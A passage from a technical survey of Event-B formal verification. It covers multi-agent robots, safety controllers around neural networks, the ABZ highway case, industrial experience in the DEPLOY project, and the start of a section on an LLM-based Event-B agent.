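A station's map may be out of date for other stations' zones, but an invariant requires it to match the true state of the station's own zones. A station that took over a failed neighbor's zones with an old map would violate this invariant, so the takeover event has a guard that requires the station to have accurate information about those zones first. Other events send robots to a station with no working robots left, or away from a station that has finished its zones.

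The development produced more than 230 proof obligations. Rodin discharged about 80% of them automatically, leaving roughly 46 for a person. The team writes that the work uncovered missing requirements. The final model is a single machine, not yet split into components. The convergence proof covers only the two task events, so it would not rule out a run in which two stations send the same idle robots back and forth forever.

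*Formal Development of Resilient Distributed Systems* (Pereverzeva, 2015) turned this approach into reusable patterns for stating a goal, dividing it into subgoals, assigning agents to the subgoals and modelling agent failures. If one of two cooperating agents disappears, the thesis's model keeps their relationship with an empty place in it. For critical tasks, the engineer has to prove that another agent eventually fills that place.

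The Event-B proof assumes that at least one robot always survives, but it does not show how likely that is. For example, if each of five robots breaks down independently in one mission out of ten, all five fail in one mission out of 100,000. If they also share a software fault that disables the whole fleet in one mission out of 1,000, the assumption fails about a hundred times as often. Pereverzeva therefore combines Event-B with PRISM, a model checker for systems whose steps have probabilities, to compare recovery strategies by reliability and performance. PRISM needs a fixed number of robots, so its results are less general than the Event-B proofs.

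### Agents that choose their own plans

The cleaning robots take orders from a base station. A more independent robot may run a belief-desire-intention (BDI) program, which keeps a set of beliefs about the world and a library of plans for its goals. When an event requires a response, the robot picks a plan whose condition follows from its beliefs.

*Encoding BDI Syntax with Theories in Event-B* (Xu, Rivière and colleagues, 2026) represents a full BDI language called CAN using Event-B theories, which add types and operators to the mathematical language. One of the added types represents agent programs, with constructors for single actions, sequences, concurrent programs, and goals that the agent retries until they succeed or fail permanently. Earlier work with proof assistants covered only simpler languages in which plans consist of actions alone.

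Their example is a rover that drives along waypoints and can detour to a charger. Its power is high, low or empty, and each move lowers it by one level. One of its plans is

`navigate(Z) : at(X) ∧ next(X,Y) ∧ ¬power(empty) ← movement(X,Y); navigate(Z)`

In words, to reach Z from X, move to the next waypoint Y if the battery is not empty, then continue.

Xu and colleagues build three machines on the theories. In the first, a single event performs any action whose precondition follows from the beliefs. The second has a separate event for each action, and the third adds flags that force the actions into the order the plans require. Xu and colleagues then try to prove that the rover never believes its battery is empty. The proof fails because the plan's condition allows a move when the power is low, and that move empties the battery. With the condition `¬power(low)`, the proof succeeds.

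This result has two limits. The invariant concerns what the rover believes, so with a faulty battery sensor it could hold even when the rover has stopped. The theories also encode only the syntax of CAN, not its rules for selecting plans. The modellers therefore chose the flags in the third machine by hand, and there is no proof that the machine behaves as the agent program would. Xu and colleagues say that encoding these rules is their next step.

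Event-B can also cover just one component of a robot. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2025), in *Adventures in FRET and Specification*, describe an inspection rover in which one agent chooses the hottest location as the next goal, a planner computes routes around obstacles and another agent picks the shortest. They wrote 28 requirements in a structured form of English and checked them mainly with the model checker Kind2, using Event-B for planner properties that Kind2 could not verify. Of the six requirements in the Event-B model, only two are invariants to prove, and the other four are axioms. Other teams use other notations for such robots, including Quint and ASMETA in the two planetary rover talks in *ABZ 2026, Program*.

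### A safety controller around a learned one

Engineers cannot model a neural network's decision rules as guards because the rules are not written down. Instead, they usually allow the network to produce any output in the model and prove safety for every output.

M1 already leaves room for this. Its event `grant` can give any free pad to any drone. Suppose the operators train a network to choose the pair, and a variable `choice` holds its latest output. The refined event only needs one more guard:

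```
grant  refines grant
  any d, p where
    grd1:  d ∈ DRONE
    grd2:  p ∈ free
    grd3:  d ↦ p = choice
  then  free := free ∖ {p}
        sent := sent ∪ {d ↦ p}  end
```

All the safety proofs about M1 still hold whatever the network proposes, because the controller checks `p ∈ free` before it sends a permit. But a network that kept proposing an occupied pad would stop the whole fleet from getting permits, so the design also needs a simple fallback rule, such as granting the first free pad to the drone that has waited longest.

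The Simplex safety architecture applies this idea to vehicles. An advanced controller, which may be a neural network, normally drives, and a decision module switches between it and a baseline controller that is simple enough to verify. Kobayashi, Bondu and Ishikawa (2024) model such a system for a self-driving car in *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement*.

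Their safety rules come from responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS). An RSS rule consists of a condition on the current state and a proper response, which is a maneuver that keeps the car safe if it starts while the condition holds. When following another car, for example, the condition is a minimum distance and the response is to brake. These rules prevent collisions but may leave the car unable to reach its destination. The goal-aware version of RSS therefore divides a trip into stages and calculates their conditions backwards from the last stage, so that each stage ends in a state where the next one can start.

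In the case study, a car has to move over two lanes, between two other cars, and stop at a given point on the shoulder. The last stage starts when the car is already in the shoulder lane. Its condition is that the car can still stop in time with comfortable braking:

`φ(x, v):  target − x ≥ v² ÷ (2∗b)`

Here `x` is the car's position, `v` its speed and `b` the comfortable braking rate. Three machines model this stage.

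**The whole car.** The first machine has only `x` and `v`, with φ as an invariant, and a single event for one control cycle. Its main guards, in simplified notation, are:

```
run
  any x1, v1 where
    speed:    0 ≤ v1 ≤ vmax
    stop:     φ(x1, v1)
    reach_x:  x ≤ x1 ≤ x + v + amax÷2
    reach_v:  v − bmax ≤ v1 ≤ v + amax
  then  x := x1   v := v1  end
```

The last two guards describe what the engine and brakes can do in one cycle. The guard `stop` requires only that the result preserve the invariant, and later machines have to model how the car achieves it.

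**The switch.** The second machine adds a variable `ctrl`, which records the controller in charge, and splits `run` into four events, one for each combination of the controller now and the controller in the next cycle. The events for the advanced controller drop the guard `stop`, because nobody can promise that a neural network will respect it. Rodin then generates an obligation to prove φ after the cycle anyway. The proof needs an invariant:

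`ctrl = AC ⇒ φ(x + v + amax÷2, v + amax)`

In words, while the advanced controller (`AC`) is in charge, the car could accelerate as hard as possible for one cycle and still stop in time. With any gentler action, the car travels less far and ends the cycle slower, so φ also holds.

The invariant must also hold after the cycle if the advanced controller stays in charge. This can be proved only if φ would hold after two cycles of full acceleration, so Kobayashi and colleagues made that the switching condition. They found it by trying to discharge the proof obligation, much as Abrial found the guards of the bridge model.

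Suppose a cycle lasts one second and the car is driving at 10 m/s, can accelerate at up to 2 m/s² and brakes comfortably at 3 m/s². After two seconds of full acceleration it would have covered 24 m, and it would need another 32.7 m to stop. At 60 m from the target, the advanced controller therefore stays in charge. At 50 m, it acts for one more cycle and then the baseline controller takes over. In the worst case, the car is then travelling at 12 m/s with 39 m to go.

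**The maneuver.** The third machine specifies what the baseline controller does: it keeps its speed for a while and then brakes. If it takes over at position x₀ and speed v₀, the two times are

`cruise = (target − x₀) ÷ v₀ − v₀ ÷ (2∗b)`  and  `brake = v₀ ÷ b`

In the example, the car cruises for 1.25 seconds, covering 15 m, then brakes for 4 seconds, covering 24 m. The guards of the baseline controller's events now contain this maneuver in place of the general requirements, and proving the GRD obligations shows that the maneuver satisfies those requirements.

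The same three steps worked for the stage before, in which the car changes lanes behind another car. Its condition also requires a distance of at least

`v² ÷ (2∗b) − w² ÷ (2∗bmax)`

from the car ahead, whose speed is `w`. This is enough to stop comfortably even if that car makes an emergency stop. Kobayashi and colleagues wrote a separate model for each stage, because the variables and safety properties differ, and reused only the order of the refinement steps.

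The proofs depend on several simplifications. The published events for the advanced controller drop `stop` but keep `speed`, so the model assumes that the learned controller never exceeds the speed limit. A real car would need a limiter to enforce this. The model also assumes that the other cars drive at constant speed. The invariants ensure that the car can still stop at the target, but not that it gets there, so a learned controller that parked 20 m short would violate none of them.

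The model also assumes perfect sensors. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest adding a second variable for the perceived position and including a safety margin. If the measured distance to the target may be wrong by up to 2 m, the decision module in the example must require 58.7 m instead of 56.7 m.

The team had to discharge every proof obligation by hand because the model uses real numbers, which standard Event-B supports only through an extension, and Rodin's automatic provers are weak on formulas from such extensions. The paper does not give the number of obligations or the hours spent proving them.

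### The ABZ 2025 highway case

The ABZ conference publishes a case study for different methods to solve. In the 2025 case study, a neural network drives a car on a highway and has to avoid colliding with other cars. Michael Leuschel, Fabian Vu and Kristin Rutenkolk wrote the task description, which came with trained networks and the simulator highway-env.

Vu, Jannik Dunkelau and Leuschel had already used ProB in 2024 to check learned agents and their safety shields on a B model of the same simulator. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) note that this model does not represent the continuous motion explicitly and does not support verifying the network itself. They solved the single-lane version with KeYmaera X, a prover for hybrid systems, which combine discrete decisions with continuous motion.

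Their model is a loop. The other car picks any acceleration it is capable of. The network's car may then react, and must do so at least every T seconds. Finally, both cars move according to differential equations. The network's car may choose an acceleration `a` only if it could still avoid a crash by braking from the next reaction onwards. When it drives behind the other car, this requires

`gap > L + v²÷(2b) + (a÷b + 1)∗(a∗T²÷2 + v∗T) − w²÷(2B)`

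Here `L` is the length of a car, `v` and `w` are the speeds of the rear and front cars, `b` is the braking the rear car can rely on and `B` is the front car's hardest braking. The formula adds the distance the rear car covers in `T` seconds to its stopping distance from the new speed, then subtracts the front car's stopping distance. If both cars drive at 30 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s², and `T` is one second, the rear car needs 30 m plus a car length to keep its speed. To accelerate at 5 m/s², it needs 65 m plus a car length.

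This rule is less restrictive than the Event-B decision module. The module uses only the car's state, assumes full acceleration and switches one cycle later, so it has to look two cycles ahead. The KeYmaera X rule tests the network's proposed action before the car carries it out, so it can allow gentle braking in a state where it would forbid accelerating.

Prebet and colleagues proved that the cars never collide on a trip of any length. They then derived a formula that a program can evaluate while the car is driving, and used it in three ways. A monitor replaces an unsafe action with braking. A shield picks the safe action that the network rates highest. An offline check searches for any input on which the network itself would act unsafely.

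Their first network did well in the simulator's default traffic, but it crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs when the car in front made emergency stops. With either the monitor or the shield, it never crashed. The offline check took 3.6 hours and found 14,917 regions of unsafe inputs. Simulations that started from these inputs produced 538 crashes in default traffic. Braking would have avoided all of them.

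A second network, trained with more emergency stops, had no crashes in 1,000 test runs. The check still found 11,059 unsafe regions, which led to 4,852 crashes in default traffic.

Some of the trouble came from differences between the written specification and the simulator:

- In the specification, the brake action always slows a moving car. In the configuration of the supplied networks, it lowers a target speed by 5 m/s. A car that drives at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s therefore speeds up to 15 m/s when it "brakes".
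- The specification allows weaker braking on some occasions, but the simulator always brakes at full strength.
- Simulated cars rarely make emergency stops, so a network has little chance to learn about them.

The proofs apply only to the specification, so the team trained new networks with a different configuration. In default traffic, the second network crashed 181 times despite making an emergency stop, which the theorem rules out. The simulator's coarse time steps caused these crashes, which disappeared with finer steps.

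The team also had to adjust the shield, which normally acts only while the traffic behaves as the model predicts. The simulator departed from the model so often that the shield would have been switched off most of the time, so the team reduced this test to checking that the current state satisfied the invariant. Any Event-B solution would have the same mismatches, since a guard requiring that braking lowers the speed does not hold in the simulator. Engineers would have to compare the model with the simulator separately.

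### Continuous motion

Kobayashi and colleagues avoid differential equations by calculating the car's position once per cycle. This discrete abstraction keeps the model in ordinary Event-B style, but its invariants apply only at the ends of cycles. Suppose two drones 10 m apart fly towards each other, each at 10 m/s. After one second they have swapped places and are again 10 m apart. A model with a one-second cycle satisfies "the drones are at least 5 m apart" in both states, even though the drones collided between them. The abstraction is harmless for a car that never reverses and only has to stop before a fixed point, because if the car is short of the point at the end of a cycle, it was short of it throughout.

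Proving properties between the cycles requires a model that includes the motion. Prebet and Platzer (2026) explain in *Refactoring-as-Propositions* that Event-B's basic logic cannot express continuous evolution, so engineers have to add it through theories. With the Theory plug-in, they can introduce real numbers, functions of time and differential equations as types and operators, and state their laws as axioms. Rodin can then generate the usual proof obligations, but its provers have no rules for calculus beyond those axioms.

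Hybrid Event-B changes the method by adding events that last for some time, whereas ordinary events happen at an instant. The new events describe how variables change meanwhile, for example with a differential equation. According to Prebet and Platzer, Hybrid Event-B can be used with Rodin to generate the proof obligations for refinement. Michael Butler and Richard Banach applied it to a cruise control system in 2013.

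KeYmaera X's modelling language includes differential equations. The formula `[α]φ` states that φ holds after every run of the program α. A continuous motion may stop at any moment, so proving φ after the motion means proving it at every moment along the way, and attempting the proof would expose the drones' collision. The tool sends real arithmetic problems to specialised solvers. People had to find the invariants and write scripts of roughly a hundred steps for each of the two main highway proofs, and KeYmaera X checks either proof in under 20 seconds.

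Prebet and Platzer also support refinement in this setting. In their logic, "α refines β" is itself a formula, so an engineer can prove that changing part of a system is harmless and transfer the safety proof to the new version. Refinement in Event-B relates whole machines, whereas here it can relate two fragments of a program and may depend on facts that hold only at that point.

One of their examples resembles the step from M0 to M1. A car has to stop before position m. In the simple version, it notices the exact moment at which it reaches the last safe braking point,

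`θ = m − v² ÷ (2B)`

where B is its braking rate. No real controller watches continuously, so the final version checks only every T seconds and uses the earlier limit

`θ − (A÷B + 1)∗(A∗T²÷2 + T∗v)`

where A is its acceleration. The correction is the same one that appears in the highway formula. Four small refactorings lead from the first version to the second. They remove an unneeded branch, add a clock, tighten the test for accelerating and replace the continuous watch with the time limit. The only substantial proof left is that the car cannot pass θ within T seconds.

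A second example is ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of collisions between aircraft. An earlier proof used a definition of the safe region that was easy to reason about but too slow for an aircraft's computer. Transferring the proof to the fast definition had taken more than 200 proof steps, but it took only 16 as a local refinement.

Adding a variable to a program can remove behaviour that a safety proof needs to cover. Suppose an engineer inserts the instructions "continue only if c = 0, then set c to 1" into a program that doesn't use `c`. If `c` starts at 0, this is harmless outside a loop, but inside a loop the test fails on the second iteration. A safety proof for the altered program then covers only the first iteration of the original. Prebet and Platzer's rules for new variables exclude such changes.

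A hybrid-systems prover is the better choice when safety depends on speeds, distances and reaction times, as it does on the highway. Event-B is stronger when safety depends on which agents hold which permits, however many agents there are. The highway proof covers two cars in one lane. To check a network whose input covers up to five cars, the team assumed that each car beyond the second was faster than the one behind it.

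The drones need both kinds of proof. M2 is safe only if every real drone touches down before its lease ends. An engineer could prove this in KeYmaera X from the drone's descent speed and the strongest expected wind, then use it as an assumption in Event-B. The engineer would also have to check that the theorem and the assumption use the same clock and the same definitions of when a landing starts and ends.

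## What large developments have cost

The models described so far have at most a few hundred proof obligations each. Larger ones come mainly from the EU project DEPLOY. *Final Assessment and Integration Results* (Romanovsky and Jones, 2012) collects accounts by the project's four industrial partners, Bosch, Siemens, Space Systems Finland and SAP. The table also includes models of an aircraft's landing gear (André, Attiogbé and Lanoix, 2018, *Modelling and Analysing the Landing Gear System*) and an air traffic display (Rezazadeh, Evans and Butler, *Redevelopment of an Industrial Case Study Using Event-B and Rodin*), along with three smaller models for comparison.

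| System | Refinement steps | Obligations | Automatic | Published effort | Split into parts | Account by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start/stop system for cars | – | 4,215 | 90% | 45 days to write the model, proofs excluded | found no suitable method | Bosch, in Romanovsky and Jones |
| Landing gear | 8 | 619 | 88% | – | planned for the end | André and colleagues |
| Byzantine agreement | – | 322 | 23% | 3 person-months | – | Krenický and Ulbrich |
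| Replicated database | – | 307 | 62% | – | – | Yadav |
| Cleaning robots | 6 | over 230 | 80% | – | no | Pereverzeva and colleagues |
| BepiColombo, telecommands | 5 | 205 | 100% | – | into two parts | Salehi Fathabadi |
| BepiColombo, on-board software | 7 | – | – | – | no | Iliasov and colleagues |
| Air traffic display | 6 | under about 20 per step | – | – | no | Rezazadeh and colleagues |

The number of obligations is a poor guide to the work involved. Krenický and Ulbrich had to prove about 250 obligations by hand. Bosch had to prove 425 by hand for a model 13 times the size, but 400 of them took less than a minute each.

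### Two car systems at Bosch

Bosch modelled a cruise control and then a start/stop system, which switches the engine off at a red light and on again when the driver presses the clutch. For the cruise control, the engineers spent about 300 working hours restructuring the requirements, which cut the number of separate statements by more than 40%. Writing the Event-B model took four months, partly because the requirements and the model had different structures. For the start/stop system, the engineers first described the behavior as state machines and then translated these into events. Writing this model took six weeks.

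The six weeks exclude the time spent on the state machines, so some of the work had only moved to an earlier phase. The team had also gained experience from the first system and wrote the second set of requirements itself. Bosch gives the two figures as 120 and 45 days, which look like calendar days, and does not say how many people were involved.

The proofs were easier than Bosch had expected. Of the 425 obligations that needed a person, 400 took less than a minute each, 12 took less than an hour each and 13 took longer. The 412 shorter proofs therefore took at most 19 hours in total. The other 13, about 0.3% of all the obligations, may have taken most of the time.

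Bosch still concluded that "Rodin does not scale with large applications." The start/stop model was small by industrial standards, but Rodin was slow on it and crashed several times, especially with many plug-ins installed. Engineers could not properly work in parallel or keep versions of their proofs. Bosch also found no practical way to model a closed-loop controller, which continuously corrects a quantity such as the car's speed, so it could not prove properties of that continuous behavior.

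Mazzara, Jones and Iliasov (2016), in *Lessons from DEPLOYment*, describe the same work from the method developers' point of view. Rodin's interface worked poorly with machines of a few dozen events. The Bosch team complained most about text editing, the slow interactive prover and the liveness proof obligations, which were very large disjunctions. M0's deadlock-freeness theorem has two parts, one for each event, so a machine with 60 events would need 60. ProB's constraint solving handled many of these obligations very well.

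Mazzara and colleagues also contrast academic and industrial models. Researchers keep a model small and concentrate on a difficult property. Industrial engineers work from a full requirements document, so their models are large but often shallow, with many purely descriptive parts. For example, an academic model can treat a message as a single value, while an industrial one may have to give it dozens of attributes, each needing variables and simple but tedious refinement proofs.

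### A spacecraft's software in one flat model

Space Systems Finland modelled the part of BepiColombo's software that controls two X-ray instruments. This software receives telecommands (instructions from the ground), checks them, has them carried out and sends back telemetry (reports and scientific data). The requirements document has several hundred pages. According to Iliasov and colleagues, the engineers started with the general flow of commands and replies, then used seven refinements to add the processing stages, message types, software components, their operating modes and the various reports.

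The final machine had 61 events, 38 invariants and 20 variables. Its contexts had 207 axioms, and the text ran to more than 40 pages without the data structures. The model was hard to reuse, and separate teams had no good way to develop its subsystems independently.

According to the company's chapter in the DEPLOY assessment, Rodin used so much memory that it sometimes stopped responding. It could also fail to prove obligations that it had earlier proved automatically, although their content was the same. This happened even in medium-sized models. In interactive proofs, much of the time went into selecting the necessary hypotheses and removing the others, because Rodin often missed obvious conclusions when many hypotheses were selected.

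The company also worried about contradictory axioms. A careful user could complete any number of proofs without noticing a contradiction, since no single proof need use the conflicting axioms together. It wanted Rodin to offer a way to prove that the axioms are consistent. ProB can look for values that satisfy all the axioms, but the engineers found this difficult for their more detailed machines.

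Modelling improved the requirements by exposing ambiguities, but the engineers could not say whether a thorough inspection would have had the same effect. ProB also found a deadlock in their first abstract machine.

In August and September 2010, the company remodelled a few of the requirements using modules with interfaces. In the design that Iliasov and colleagues published, a single event that calls a validation module replaces a group of events for accepting and rejecting different kinds of telecommand. The engineers judged that their experiment had met all its goals except possibly keeping the proof effort reasonable, though the effort was more reasonable than in some earlier experiments.

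Modules also made proofs harder to read, because the interactive prover displayed the plug-in's translation instead of the original model. According to a DEPLOY report excerpted in Law Insider's *Experience at SSF Sample Clauses*, much of the time went into finding and avoiding bugs, but memory problems no longer dominated the work. This is weak evidence that modules solved the memory problem, because the experiment covered only a few of the requirements, and a flat model of those might also have fit in memory.

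The company next modelled a system that controls a satellite's attitude and orbit. The engineers wrote the requirements as an Ada program in less than a month, then translated it into Event-B statement by statement. They stopped in January 2010, after modelling the whole program, mainly because proving the invariants was too much work. The published version, *Event-B Project DepSatSpec015Model000* (Varpaaniemi, 2010), contains all the events but only a few of the invariants.

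Many people in the Event-B community object to modelling a program line by line because it skips the abstract model, where proofs are easy. The company replied that verifying source code directly has long been a mainstream approach. Researchers at Newcastle and Åbo Akademi modelled similar systems in the usual way, refining one architectural layer at a time, and say this approach scales well. The assessment gives no proof counts or hours for either approach, so it cannot settle the dispute.

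The third system was a protocol by which several computers agree on a satellite's operating mode. Attempts to prove its invariants in Rodin failed. ProB checked the protocol for three modes and two computers, but ran out of memory with three computers. The engineers then ran the model checker NuSMV on several processors for several weeks and found no violation within a limited number of steps. An engineer found an error in the written specification by reading it.

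Almost a third of the company's staff tried the method during DEPLOY. When the project ended, no commercial project there was using it.

### The same software in two parts

Salehi Fathabadi modelled the handling of BepiColombo's telecommands at the University of Southampton, taking the company's flat models as the specification. The model follows each telecommand through checks of its syntax and meaning and the replies to Earth. It is smaller than the company's model partly because it leaves out some features, such as the instruments' operating modes.

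Three refinements divided five abstract events into 16. By then, each event belonged to the core software, the instruments or an exchange between the two. Salehi Fathabadi then split the machine by shared events and refined the core twice more.

| Machine | Variables | Events |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model before the split | 16 | 16 |
| Core, after the split | 12 | 14 |
| Devices, after the split | 4 | 9 |
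| Core, after two more refinements | 20 | 22 |

The split divided the variables between the two parts but copied seven events into both, so the number of events rose from 16 to 23. The larger part, the core, benefited least because it contained most of the system. After two refinements it had 20 variables and 22 events, whereas without the split the same refinements would have produced a machine with 24 of each.

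Three of the seven shared events were avoidable. Salehi Fathabadi's plug-in, which turns a tree of events into a machine, had added a guard to the core's own checking events. The guard required that the telecommand had not been sent to a device. This condition used one of the devices' variables, so the events became shared. The guard was also redundant, because another one already checked the telecommand's intended recipient. Salehi Fathabadi's earlier, handwritten version of the model lacked the extra guard and had only four shared events.

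The split also left the core with no record of sending telecommands to devices. The event that sends a telecommand updates only a device variable, so the core's half of the event has no action. On its own, the core could send the same telecommand repeatedly. Salehi Fathabadi suggests adding a record to the core before the split and leaves this to future work.

Atomicity decomposition, the technique behind the trees, had a clearer effect on the proofs. Rodin discharged all 205 obligations of the plug-in's model automatically. The handwritten model had slightly fewer obligations, but nine of them needed interactive proofs. One cause was a weak gluing invariant:

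`TCExecute_Ok ⊆ TC_Validation_Ok`

The first set contains the telecommands that have passed the detailed model's checks, and the second contains those the abstract model has accepted. To refine the abstract event, the engineer has to prove that a telecommand is not yet in the second set, knowing only that it is not in the first. The subset relation does not imply this, because the second set may be larger. Salehi Fathabadi had to add further invariants, which lengthened the model and added proof obligations. The plug-in specifies that the two sets are equal, which makes the proof immediate.

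This comparison has limits. The handwritten model came first, so its author knew the problem better the second time. Most of the 205 obligations concern the links between successive models, which are easier to prove than a deep safety property. Both versions use the same split, so the comparison measures the effect of the plug-in and not of the split.

### The landing gear

The landing gear was the case study for the ABZ conference in 2014. When the pilot moves a handle, two redundant computers read triplicated sensors and operate valves that open the doors, move the gear and close the doors. André and colleagues first modelled the doors, the gear, the sensors and the computers, treating the two computers as one unit. They proved, for example, that the valves for extending and retracting the gear are never on at the same time, and that the gear moves only when the doors are open. They then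 refined that unit into two computers.

The 66 obligations that nobody proved are almost all in this second phase. Adding up the figures for each machine gives:

| Phase | Obligations | Automatic | By hand | Unproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One computing unit, five machines | 243 | 240 | 1 | 2 |
| Two computers, four refinements | 376 | 307 | 5 | 64 |

André and colleagues attribute the unproved obligations to the binding invariants, which link each input or output of the system to those of the two computers. One of these invariants is

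`extend_EV ∈ ran(k_extend_EV)`

The invariant requires the command to the valve to match the output of at least one computer. A separate event merges the two outputs into the command. If both computers can switch their outputs on before that event happens, the command is still off and the invariant is briefly false. In that case no prover could discharge the obligation, and the model would need changing. André and colleagues do not say whether the 66 obligations are false or just hard to prove. Until someone settles this, the safety properties from the first phase are not guaranteed to hold for the version with two computers.

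The model covers the sequence that extends the gear but not the one that retracts it, and it omits the timing requirements. A full model would have more than 619 obligations.

Rodin proved most obligations efficiently, but it ran short of memory and became very slow as the model grew. In response, André and colleagues took many small refinement steps, but found that they needed even smaller ones. ProB's model checker could handle only the early machines, and its animator froze on the later ones.

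The developers originally planned to separate the computers from the physical equipment before refining the computers. They kept the equipment in the model instead, because they wanted to animate the complete system throughout. In the end, the unsplit model was too large to animate.

### Trains, air traffic and business software

Siemens had used the B method for railway software for more than 15 years before DEPLOY, and it wanted to know whether Event-B could be used for whole systems. Its engineers modelled the function that manages a train control system's operating modes. They soon decided that proving safety without modelling failures was pointless, since the result would cover only a system in which nothing goes wrong. But after they added failures, they could not prove some safety obligations, because a rare combination of failures can make any design unsafe. The real requirement is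 that such combinations are sufficiently improbable. The engineers included a probability as a variable in a single machine, but this did not work across refinements.

Siemens gained more from ProB, which it used to check track data against the assumptions in its B software models. For the first trial, on a line in San Juan, it sent ProB's developers 23,000 lines of B without mentioning any errors. ProB found four errors in about 17 minutes. Siemens had already found the same four by hand in about a person-month. ProB then became part of the company's regular process and cut the checking time from two or three days per project to two or three hours. In the latest data for four lines in Algiers, São Paulo and Paris, it checked 18,794 properties and found 69 that were false.

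This success involved checking fixed data, which does not require invariants, refinement or interactive proof. It is therefore better evidence for using ProB than for developing systems in Event-B. Siemens reported that system engineers were reluctant to learn Event-B, that railway standards did not explain how to use formal methods, and that certification would require validating Rodin and its plug-ins. Railway engineers have continued to try the method at system level, as in the moving-block model that Felix Schaber of Hitachi Rail described in 2025.

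Rezazadeh and colleagues remodelled part of CDIS, a system that shows airport and flight data to air traffic controllers in London. Praxis, the original developer, had produced about 1,200 pages of formal specification and 3,000 pages of design documents. The delivered system had fewer defects than comparable ones, but nobody had proved the specification consistent. The specified operations also updated every screen at the same instant, whereas the real screens receive data with a delay, so the design could not be a refinement of the specification.

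The new abstract model is just under four pages long. Six refinements add features such as time, page overlays and highlighting, each with fewer than about 20 proof obligations. But this model, too, first updated all screens at once. To include the delays, the team had to extend the abstract model to store the history of the data and let each screen show an older version. They could then refine this history into a central database and a local copy for each screen. No later refinement could have added the delay to the first model, which is why the choice of atomic steps matters more than most other early decisions.

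SAP avoided training developers in Event-B by hiding it from them. Developers drew business processes in a familiar notation, software translated the drawings into formal models, and tools such as ProB generated tests from those models. Seven development teams tried the system after a two-hour workshop, with about one more hour of support per person. They requested 47 changes, mostly about usability, and SAP decided to introduce the system across the whole product area. SAP's researchers were less satisfied with refinement proofs. Software could generate the refinement between two of SAP's models, but proving it always required a lot of manual work to find the hidden relationships between them.

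### What drives the cost

The number of INV obligations depends on how many events and invariants a machine has. M1 has 15 INV obligations from 24 pairs of an event and an invariant, counting initialisation as an event. Space Systems Finland's last machine, with 61 events and 38 invariants, has 2,318 pairs. Doubling both the events and the invariants would quadruple the number of pairs.

Refinement reduces this work because invariants carry over to later machines, which kept each step small in the air traffic model. Splitting a machine also reduces the work, but less so when the parts share events. In BepiColombo, splitting cut the number of variable-event pairs by only a fifth, from 256 to 204. Splitting works best when the parts are similar in size and interact rarely.

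Large models also make each proof harder by lengthening its list of hypotheses. In Space Systems Finland's model, the axioms and invariants alone supplied at least 245 hypotheses. SAP found that, for some of its models, a plug-in that selects the relevant hypotheses greatly increased the number of proofs completed automatically. Splitting a model also shortens the list, but some of the lost invariants may be needed, as `parts` was for the drones.

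Late changes also take a lot of work. Mazzara and colleagues write that nobody can foresee all the major design decisions, so developers work by trial and error and lose proofs with each reorganisation. André and colleagues had the same difficulty. If they had missed a variable in the abstract model, they would have had to reconsider all the refinements that introduced the two computers. Modules limit the rework as long as the interface stays the same, but if it changes, the work on both sides has to change too.

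Rodin's memory use adds to all this effort because it makes engineers wait and can turn automatic proofs into manual ones. Engineers who respond with many small refinements, as André and colleagues did, have more machines to maintain.

Training seems to take less effort than finding good abstractions. Space Systems Finland estimated that a trained person could build a model of medium complexity in a few weeks, although the work was more frustrating than programming for the same length of time. Bosch's engineers started with no knowledge of Event-B and became largely independent, but they could ask experts throughout. Mazzara and colleagues concluded that DEPLOY's short course in 2008 was not enough and that longer cooperation works better. They also describe splitting a model as an art that requires skill and experience, and the industrial partners found the available techniques hard to use.

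### How far to trust the figures

People who develop Event-B, its plug-ins or its theory wrote most of these accounts. Salehi Fathabadi both developed and evaluated a plug-in, and Butler, who co-wrote the air traffic paper, helped create Event-B. The DEPLOY assessment is more informative because the users wrote about their own work. But they belonged to a project meant to bring Event-B into industry, and one of the assessment's two reviewers was Michael Leuschel, the lead developer of ProB. The users' criticisms are therefore more convincing than their praise. Some of the praise is well supported, though. In the San Juan trial, for example, ProB's developers did not know that there were errors to find.

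Abandoned projects seldom lead to publications. Space Systems Finland's unfinished satellite model is public largely because DEPLOY required reports and shared its models. Lists of users can also give too favorable an impression. The Event-B wiki's *Industrial Projects* includes the company's work on BepiColombo and satellite control, but those entries omit that no commercial project at the company had adopted Event-B by 2012.

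The number of obligations and the share proved automatically both depend on how the engineer writes the model. Merging M0's two invariants into one would cut its obligations from six to three without changing the meaning. If a model has nine easy obligations and one hard one, 90% are proved automatically. Writing each easy condition as two separate ones makes 18 of 19 obligations easy and raises the share to 95%, but the manual work is the same. Salehi Fathabadi's plug-in, which keeps guards separate, has a small effect of this kind. Hours of manual proof would be a better measure, but Bosch is the only industrial partner in the assessment to report them, and only in broad ranges.

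Developers of the method have answered some criticisms. Mazzara and colleagues write that Event-B's core is deliberately small and that plug-ins should supply what it lacks. In response to Bosch, developers built at least four plug-ins, including one for records, which represent a message with many attributes as one object. The developers admit that the first versions did not meet Bosch's expectations and that they should have spent more time on the company's requirements. They had also improved the text editor and rebuilt the interactive prover's interface. Space Systems Finland agreed that Rodin was much more convenient by the end of DEPLOY than at the start. Mazzara and colleagues also argue that no single formalism suits a whole project from requirements to code, so engineers should use Event-B only where it fits.

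The accounts of slow performance all date from 2014 or earlier, so none concerns a current version of Rodin. Computers now have more memory, and the provers have improved. Varpaaniemi's satellite model is a Rodin archive, so someone could load it into Rodin 3.10 and measure its performance to see how much of the trouble came from the tool. Measuring the value of splitting would take a larger experiment, in which comparable teams develop the same system with and without a split and record their hours.

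## Having a language model write the model and the proofs

Much of the human effort in large Event-B developments goes into choosing refinement steps, finding invariants and finishing proofs. Large language models can now attempt all three. *Event-B Agent* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that turns a list of English requirements into a chain of Event-B machines with proofs. The program uses GPT-5 for the steps that need judgement, and Rodin and ProB to check the results.

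### How Event-B Agent works

The example is a search for the smallest value of a function `f` on the numbers from 0 to n − 1. Under requirement FUN-1, when the search ends, the index `j` must be in the domain of `f` and `f(j)` must be the minimum. Five more requirements describe a loop that scans the values with a second index, `i`.

The program first prompts GPT-5 to divide the requirements among refinement steps and to propose gluing invariants in English. Here the first machine covers only FUN-1 and picks a correct `j` in one step. The second adds the loop, with the gluing invariant that `f(j)` is the smallest value scanned so far.

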